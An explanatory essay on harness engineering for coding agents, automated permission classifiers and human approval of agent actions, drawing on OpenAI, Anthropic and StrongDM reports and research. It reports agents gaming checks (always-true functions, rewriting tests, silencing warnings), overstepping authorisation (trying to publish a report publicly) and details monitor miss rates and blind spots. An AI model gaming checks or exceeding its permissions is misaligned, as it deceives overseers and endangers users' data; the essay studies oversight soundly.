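A researcher who checks the leg graph for one fly has to check it again for the next. The lab could instead write a short program that tests whether the left and right legs alternate, and have the agent run it on every recording. People who favour this sort of repair see a repeated correction as a sign of a flaw in the system. The correction improves one run but leaves the agent just as likely to repeat the mistake, much as hospital staff who borrow a missing supply from another ward leave their own shelf empty for the next shift.

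### In the loop and on the loop

A researcher who types "these legs should alternate" is still in the loop by Morris's distinction, even though the agent does the work, because the correction changes only this result. Adding the test puts the researcher on the loop because it changes the harness.

Morris accepts that a developer can often fix in seconds code that an agent keeps getting wrong. But agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a team that checks every line can work only as fast as its reviewers. Programmers found problems sooner when they began running tests as they worked instead of handing finished code to a separate testing team. Morris expects agents to improve in the same way if they can measure the quality of their own code.

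In his London talk *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo goes further and counts every time he has to type "continue" as a failure of the harness to specify what finishing the task means. That is too sweeping, since a user who clarifies a vague request may be supplying information that no harness could have contained. Still, it explains why his team responds to a failure by asking what the agent lacked.

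### The repair cycle for a missing timeout

*Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview with Lopopolo, gives the example of a program that calls another service over the network without a timeout, a limit on how long it waits for a reply. The service stops answering, the program hangs, and the on-call engineer gets an alert. Adding a timeout to that one call ends the emergency. In his talk, Lopopolo admits that he used to merge such a fix and then forget about it, which left the next network call open to the same fault.

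The repair starts with asking what capability or information was missing. Here, nobody had written down that every network call needs a timeout. The model was trained on plenty of code both with and without timeouts, and had no way to infer which this team wanted. So when Lopopolo asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the call, he also asks it to add the requirement to the team's reliability documentation.

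Documentation works only if the agent reads and follows it. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found that its projects diverged when it didn't consistently present or enforce its written guidance. When documentation isn't enough, Lopopolo's team turns the written rule into code. For timeouts, it can use a linter, a program that scans source code for forbidden patterns, to reject any network call that lacks a timeout or a retry. The linter's error message explains how to fix the call, so the agent gets the instruction when it needs it, even if the documentation is no longer in its context.

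Then the agent does the task again. Symphony, the software OpenAI's team built to manage its agents, has a "rework" state for rejected pull requests that discards the agent's work and starts over. Lopopolo wants the team to fix whatever caused the bad attempt before the agent tries again. Starting over tests the repair better than patching the rejected code does, because patched code could look fine even if the new rule did nothing. One good rerun could also be luck, so a careful team would try several.

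The podcast's host objected that the author of a permanent rule may not have thought of its exceptions. For example, a timeout that suits a quick lookup could cut off a long upload. Lopopolo answered that his team's prompts let agents push back. The team began allowing this after its coding agent acted on every comment from the AI reviewers and some changes never settled. The coding agent may now defer or reject a comment, and the reviewers lean towards merging. A linter rule, by contrast, allows only the exceptions someone writes into it.

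### OpenAI's experiment

Lopopolo's team tried to build an entire product this way. The essay *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that they started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a ban on handwritten code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this before the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Human review of pull requests before merging was optional.

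The ban forced repairs to the system because nobody could fix the code by hand instead. A programmer who can edit the code can fix a fault in ten minutes or spend an afternoon on its cause, and with a deadline approaching, most would choose the quick fix. On Lopopolo's team, a feature that Codex couldn't build stayed unbuilt until somebody divided it into smaller pieces or gave Codex a tool it lacked.

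As Codex produced more code, the team ran out of time to test it by hand. The engineers made it possible to launch a separate copy of the app for each change and gave Codex access to a browser, the logs and performance measurements. Codex could then reproduce a bug and check its own fix. It could also follow instructions such as keeping startup under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the result. This preparation was slow. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he worked ten times more slowly than he would have by hand.

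The ban didn't prevent all repetitive human work. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday, 20% of its week, cleaning up the results, but couldn't keep pace with the agents. So the engineers wrote rules they call "golden principles," such as using a shared helper function instead of writing another version of it. Background agents now scan regularly for violations and open small pull requests to correct them. A person can review most of these pull requests in less than a minute.

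In his talk, Lopopolo describes the Fridays a little differently, as time set aside to eliminate the causes of that week's bad code. Engineers sorted their review comments by the role they had been playing, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer. They then created an AI reviewer for each role to compare every new change with that role's documentation. This let engineers write a rule once instead of repeating the same comment on many pull requests.

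Newcomers may benefit most from this. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), by the time the team had seven engineers, new hires were making it faster within two weeks. New programmers usually have to learn a team's habits before they contribute much, but here many of those habits were already in the harness.

### How much the harness explains

Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. No second team built the same product under ordinary rules, so he has no real project to compare his with. Lines of code and merged pull requests are also weak measures of progress, particularly for agents that tend to write too much.

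The model also changed during the experiment. The team started with GPT-5 and was merging about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day at the end of December. When the engineers returned from their holidays, they had GPT-5.2, and the rate rose to between five and ten. Lopopolo says nobody had done any other work on the repository in the meantime. The jump came from the new model, though the harness may have helped it do so well.

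New models can also make a harness obsolete. A later version of Codex could run commands in the background and was less likely to wait for slow ones, so the team redesigned its whole build system to finish builds in under a minute.

In *Harness Engineering*, a memo on the experiment, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also finds that the safeguards in the essay mostly protect the code's internal quality, and says it lacks an account of how the team verified that the product did what users needed. The essay does describe Codex operating the app and recording videos before and after a fix, but it gives no figures for the faults those checks missed. The team also kept an important human check, since a person must approve a smoke test (a quick trial of the app's basic functions) before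 each release.

Starting from an empty repository made the work easier. Böckeler compares adding a harness to old code with running an analysis tool on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects will get the same results without a similar investment. He also doesn't know whether a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over years. Five months is too short to settle Horthy's doubts about code that nobody reads.

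Flexcompute, which makes simulation software, published a programmer's account of building a mathematical library of about 80,000 lines, almost all of it written by agents. The programmer added each automated check to the agents' harness after seeing a failure. For example, when the agent's code failed a type check, the agent would first add a comment that silenced the warning, so the harness now blocks new comments of that kind. Another check introduces small faults into the lines the agent has just changed and blocks the change if the tests still pass.

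After the programmer switched to the full harness on 16 February 2026, the share of commits that touched test files rose from about 41% to 76%, largely because the harness required tests with every change to the running code. The share of commits that fixed bugs stayed at about 11%, but the average commit grew from 668 added lines to 1,187, so there may have been fewer bugs per line. However, the data end on 24 February, and many bugs take longer than eight days to surface.

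### StrongDM's ban on human review

Morris imagines agents eventually proposing changes to their own harness and scoring each one for risk, cost and benefit, with the harness adopting some automatically. He concedes that for routine work this could look much like having no people involved. A team at the security company StrongDM started near that point. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, gives the team's rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans." According to StrongDM's *Factory* site, people work only on specifying what the software should do and on "systems-level correction," which is work on the loop in Morris's sense.

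If nobody reads the code, the tests have to be very good, and the team's first tests weren't. The agents found that they could pass a narrow test with a function that always returns "true". They could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase, away from the agents. A language model judges the results, and the team estimates what fraction of attempts would satisfy a user.

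StrongDM had agents build working imitations of services that its product connects to, including Slack and Google Drive, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. Three people had working demonstrations of this setup three months after they began. The product manages who has access to what across a company's services, and Willison considers this the last kind of software anyone would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code.

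A demonstration can't show that such a product is safe, and McCarthy publishes no figures on defects or security holes. The scenarios cover only situations that someone, or some agent, thought of. In access control, the damaging fault could be an unusual combination of permissions that no scenario includes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the two rules also invert how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

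The method is expensive too. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

### When a repair pays for itself

If a correction takes 10 minutes and a repair takes 3 hours, the repair has saved as much time as it took after 18 recurrences. Only future recurrences count, though past ones help predict how often the fault will return. A team that runs into the fault every working day recovers the time in less than four weeks. A person who runs into it once a month needs a year and a half, and by then a new model may have made the repair unnecessary.

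A rule that catches only two-thirds of recurrences saves less than seven minutes per recurrence on average, so it needs 27 recurrences to break even. Maintenance and false alarms raise that number. But agents can do much of the repair. If Codex writes the rule and an engineer spends 20 minutes checking it, two recurrences are enough. This is the best reason to expect more repairs to be worthwhile now than when people had to write every check themselves. The calculation also counts only time. If the next recurrence could delete a shared branch, engineers shouldn't wait for 18 recurrences before fixing the system.

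However, fixing the system helps only if a rule can detect the mistake. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) reports that ordinary software checks reliably find structural problems such as duplicate code and missing tests. AI reviewers can catch some overcomplicated solutions, but they cost more. Neither reliably detects when an agent has misdiagnosed a problem or misunderstood its instructions, as in the branch cleanup.

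Even structural rules may need several attempts. Flexcompute's programmer wanted the core of the library to work without NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. The first check missed the most obvious way of loading NumPy, and the programmer had to keep extending it. Ten weeks later, a manual search found well over a thousand uses of NumPy in another part of the library that didn't list it as a requirement.

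Some corrections are judgments nobody expects to make twice. The same agent once proposed deriving one family of mathematical rules from another. The programmer asked whether the reverse would be better, and the answer led to about twenty commits that day reorganising the library. Documentation can preserve that decision, but it won't prompt anyone to ask the right question about the next design.

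A harness also can't retrain the model. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher complains that current models, even with a lot of steering, add fallbacks for errors that a better design would make impossible. When software keeps sending an agent back to work without a person involved, each pass can add more of this defensive code. He has had better results translating existing code into another language and running performance experiments, where the code is either easy to check or soon thrown away. A harness can block a bad coding practice that leaves a recognisable trace, as Flexcompute's does with silenced warnings, but an unnecessary fallback is harder to block because it looks like careful programming.

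Rules are least useful when people haven't yet worked out what they want, or change their minds. A harness that stored a shopper's toothpaste brand would keep ordering that brand after the shopper stopped liking it. Lopopolo still steers Codex closely when he turns a sketch of a new product into something people can try, because he often realises what he left out only while the agent is working.

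## The case for letting the system decide when to call a person

Lopopolo can steer Codex closely when he works on one sketch at a time. Someone with several agents running for hours can't watch them all or write a rule for everything they might do. People who hold the fourth position would have software approve routine actions and call a person only for the rest.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Instead, a separate AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

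Reviewing 720 requests for ten seconds each takes two hours, enough time to spend 40 minutes on each of three requests instead. People seem to push back more on larger questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests, though this may be because plans are wrong more often. The saving is large either way, but it is worthwhile only if few of the 713 approved actions needed a person.

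### How an automated permission check works

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post explains that Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without further checks, along with file reads, code searches and other actions that can't change anything. It still applies narrow rules the user has saved, such as permission to run a code formatter, but sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

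A language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reasons through the action before making a final decision. The default rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. At first, only the repository the user is working in counts as trusted, though a company can add its own services.

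The run continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, not to work around the block. The harness calls the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but the user may hear about a problem sooner. In one incident inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

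In OpenAI's version, Codex works freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to do something outside it. OpenAI's documentation calls the arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because it changes who answers the request without giving the agent new access.

### What the March 2026 error rates mean

Anthropic's check needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, or about 40. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would have two needless blocks on average, and only about one run in seven would have none. If each needless block ended the run, auto mode would rarely finish a task that long, so it matters that the agent can try something else after a block.

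The rate also helps explain the rule about three blocks. Errors aren't independent, because an agent often retries something similar, but if they were, three needless blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Three in a row still suggests a real conflict between what the agent is trying to do and what the check allows, so it's a reasonable time to ask a person.

The more serious error is letting a dangerous action through. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the check missed 17% of them, or about nine.

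Reducing one kind of error increases the other. With only the quick first answer, the check would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the slower second look avoids about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but lets through roughly ten more of every 100 overreaching ones. If an agent overreaches ten times in 10,000 actions, the second look lets one more bad action through and avoids about 810 retries. Most programmers would probably accept that, though a team working on a live database might prefer the retries.

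The check missed 9 of 52 cases, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. A standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That range assumes the cases are typical, and they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to detect. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, which is a more precise estimate but for a different problem.

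Later results also come from synthetic cases. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the check reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate on real work. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of overreach cases.

Anthropic considered 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. However, it later found that the check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That measures how much attention auto mode saves, but not how many of the missing interruptions would have been useful.

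### When an agent should ask

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were about whether the user had consented, which one question to the user could have settled. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the interruption to the user, the delay to the work and the gradual loss of the user's trust.

In its simplest form, the rule is that the agent should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the loss from asking. Suppose an agent cleaning up branches is 90% sure that the user wants the ones on the server deleted too. If it's wrong, colleagues will spend 300 minutes recovering their work, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 300, or 30 minutes. Answering a question would take the user only two minutes, including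 the time to get back to what they were doing, so the agent should ask.

The agent then has to name a file listing what it deleted, and it's only 60% sure which name the user would like. Renaming the file takes a minute, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.4 minutes, and the agent should guess. It should ask before deleting the branches, even though it is more confident about that decision, because a mistake there is much worse. It would need to be more than 99.3% sure to delete them without asking.

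This calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. If only a colleague knows which branches matter, asking the user wastes two minutes. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions that affect the task and that users can answer. On underspecified software tasks, it matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar test, in which the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. The time of day also matters, because a question at 2 a.m. may hold up the run until morning unless the agent has other work to do in the meantime.

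### A statistical guarantee for robots

*p* is the hardest number to get, since language models are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use a model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes several next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here," and the model scores each option on how likely it is to be right.

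The researchers then calibrate those scores with conformal prediction. They collect 400 example situations, label the correct step in each, and record the model's score for it. For a target of 85% success, the basic method is to rank these 400 scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). In practice, they use a slightly more cautious threshold in case the examples are unrepresentative.

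In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The correct step will be among the options it keeps at least 85% of the time, so the robot will succeed at least that often if the person answers correctly. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the robot asks for help more often. For the same target in a kitchen task, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with one of Google's PaLM 2 models and 86% with GPT-3.5.

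A system that asks for help too often can use up most of the attention the method was meant to save. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help, but it asked in 92% of trials.

The guarantee also holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples and the person answers faithfully. A coding agent that starts work at a different company fails the first condition, and a tired user may fail the second. A success rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. A robot can meet an 85% target whether its failures are misplaced blocks or metal bowls in the microwave. The rule based on expected loss would treat those failures very differently.

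### Needless questions and silent guesses

Coding and office agents rarely have a calibrated threshold for asking a person, and their habits of asking vary widely. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could handle with full instructions and removed details, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. The agents could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 tasks that used various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the tasks without asking and on 78% when it could ask. Real users would probably help less, since they are sometimes away or unsure.

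GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its attempts at these tasks, even though agents could reliably work out the missing detail in 20 of the 100. Gemini 3 Flash made the opposite mistake on a set of coding tasks. It never asked, and its success rate was 72% with the option to ask and 73% without it. Asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate on the same tasks from 69% to 91%.

A model asks fewer questions when it is told that an interruption would be more disruptive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when researchers told it that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive. The improvement in its average score for partial progress also fell, from 25.6 points to 16.7, so some of the questions it dropped would have been useful.

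In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates for all three models on tasks from the same benchmark (87%, 79% and 32%), so how often an agent asks depends on the set-up as well as the model. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet. Some of those questions may have arisen only during the work, but when the agent could have asked at the start, waiting risked wasting about half the run's work.

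How often an agent asks is also a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and chooses correctly between asking and answering on about 84% of all requests, vague and clear. Other methods in the same comparison ask at similar rates but choose much less accurately. Instructions alone don't seem to produce good judgement about asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

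### When the agent's judgement is the defect

The main objection to letting an agent decide when to call a person is that it makes this decision with the same faulty judgement that causes its mistakes. An agent that misreads a request and is confident in its reading won't ask a person to check it.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but in the study this skill was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so general progress won't necessarily improve it. Some agents also noticed the problem too late. Told to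 cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled before finding that no suitable seat existed.

Noticing that information is missing isn't always enough to make an agent ask for help. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a run and gave the agent the option of asking. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3%, 36.7% and 94.6% of responses in three simulated environments. It could see its earlier actions, so it may sometimes have made a sensible guess about the task. But some models acknowledged in their responses that the task was missing and continued anyway.

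Supporters can answer that the agent doesn't have to make the decision. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. A reviewer can also have information the agent lacks. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check that runs each command in a sandbox, shows a reviewing model what the command did, and undoes the effects if the reviewer objects. The same cleanup command can delete disposable files in one project and source code in another, and the reviewer can see which it deleted.

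The experiment paired a GLM agent with an OpenAI reviewer. Of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six other systems. Using a reviewer from a different developer probably doesn't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues gave the same reviewer to Claude Code's auto mode, one of the six. They also put their own check into Claude Code on a second set of tasks, and harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous ones, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems. Letting the reviewer see an action's effects seems to have mattered more than the choice of reviewer. The check works only for effects the sandbox can undo, so sending an email or posting publicly still needs a decision beforehand.

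Many deployed checks are less separate than this. Anthropic's check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists the same model among the agents the check could supervise. A second copy can still catch mistakes, because it has a narrower job and doesn't see the agent's justifications. But suppose an agent takes 100 overreaching actions, and a check whose errors are independent of the agent's would miss 10 of them. If both models share a misreading that accounts for 20 of those actions, the check misses all 20 and 10% of the other 80, or 28 in total. Tests on artificial cases could overlook these shared errors. The 17% figure is more informative because it comes from a Claude model reviewing Claude's own mistakes, so it already includes the effect of some shared blind spots.

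A separate check also judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether the user wanted it, so it would let the agent spend all night comparing the wrong brand of toothpaste. And if the agent and the check both take "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite shared history, neither will call anyone. That leaves only protections that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as narrow permissions and a fixed approval gate on a few kinds of action. A gate on every deletion from the shared server would stop the agent even when both models were sure, but a person would also have to read the prompts for correct deletions.

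## Do human approvers catch dangerous actions?

A person reviewing an agent's actions on the shared server may approve dozens of correct deletions before one that would destroy a colleague's work. Supporters of approval gates expect the reviewer to notice it, and supporters of automated checks doubt that the reviewer will. Unlike much of what they disagree about, this can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer blocks.

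### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Before making its automated permission check the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The vendor changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran.

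The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
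| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 116 commands that the check allowed are the 11% Willison pointed out when he wrote about the study. They are the only ones that a human approver added after the check could still stop. The testers blocked 6 of them, about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. Having the testers review what the check allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

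People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But tiredness can't explain most of the gap between people and the check, since people also let through 83% of the early commands. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline may also partly reflect which testers saw the late commands. Unless the vendor set each planted command's position at random in advance, the late ones may have gone disproportionately to testers who were clicking through quickly from the start.

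### How far the result carries

Anthropic published these figures in the article announcing the new default, so it had a reason to want this result. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each reviewer refused in the test, and a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The check probably didn't do better by blocking too much, since it needlessly blocked only 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's earlier sample of real work. But a fair comparison would count both missed dangerous commands and refused harmless ones on the same prompts.

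With 1,053 testers, a standard 95% interval for the human catch rate runs from roughly 12% to 16%, so chance isn't much of a concern. Whether testers behave like users is harder to judge. They had no files of their own to lose, and someone with a week's work on the disk would presumably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate.

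The setting also removed the approver's main advantage, which is knowing what they authorised. The testers worked in a project built for the study, so they had no information about it that the software lacked. The experiment therefore measured whether people recognise obviously dangerous commands, not whether they notice that an ordinary command is wrong for their own project.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that about one person in seven is reliably vigilant, or that everyone is vigilant about one time in seven. An organisation could find the careful people and give them the approvals in the first case, but changing the approvers wouldn't help in the second.

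### What the 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, which is a higher rate than that of actual users.

Suppose 10,000 approval prompts include 100 dangerous commands. One reviewer refuses all 100, along with 200 harmless commands they didn't want. Another approves all 100 and refuses 300 harmless commands. Both approve 97% of the prompts. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so testing each person with one planted dangerous command is more informative than any number of approval records.

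Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, and this gap is also hard to interpret. People may well read plans more closely, since plans are in ordinary language and come up less often. But users can also reject a plan to ask for changes, and they may turn to plan mode when they expect to disagree about the approach. A plan also contains more to object to. If it bundles 16 decisions and a user objects to each 3% of the time, the user will reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) while paying no more attention to them than to single commands.

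People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they are tired of them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands skip the prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, where this is reasonable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go through automatically, while 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). So in most of the 105, there was no prompt for the user to review. Failure reports can't show how often automatic approval turns out fine, but these suggest that when people find approval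 prompts unbearable, they may end up reviewing nothing at all.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point harm scale, a 7 meant production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

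These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% with no difference in the amount of harm.

Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to score a 7. In a manual session, a saved rule could also have let the harmful command through without the person seeing it. The model's grading is also uncertain, particularly on whether a user had asked for something, because that can depend on an understanding that isn't in the transcript. The comparison is consistent with the planted-command test but adds only a little to it.

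### Why people miss what is in front of them

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with exhausting monitoring and rare emergencies that call for skills they no longer practise. The operator therefore needs more training than before. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They add that an agent's overseer is usually also its user, who has to judge the safety of each step while trying to get their own work done.

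In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. A programmer in the middle of fixing a bug, for example, may treat a permission prompt as an interruption to get rid of. Attention also declines when people answer many permission prompts, an effect called approval fatigue.

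Dangerous actions are harder to catch when they are rare. People searching for something, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, miss it more often when it seldom appears. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has learned, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly harmless too. In Anthropic's test, the planted command was the only one of its kind in the session.

Many programmers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about these requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while a third skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an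 agent to save time.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make approvers much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. That association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

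Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they give no evidence that developers review more carefully when more is at stake.

People may not notice their own inattention, either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes left a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewing a function for several minutes differs from approving a command in a few seconds, but participants missed most of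 the defects even with the extra time.

Some results suggest that attention can improve. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions fared. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure seems to have sharpened their attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an occasional visible failure won't keep an approver alert for long.

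### Fewer and clearer prompts

Supporters of approval gates can accept nearly all of this evidence. Most supporters have occasional, consequential requests in mind, while Anthropic's testers faced a stream of routine ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

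The research on rare targets applies to the share of prompts that are dangerous, not to how often prompts appear. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If every action triggers a prompt, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. If software instead clears 9,900 actions, including one dangerous one by mistake, the remaining 100 prompts contain nine dangerous actions, or about one in 11. The approver has far less to read and a much better reason to read it, but one dangerous action no longer reaches a person.

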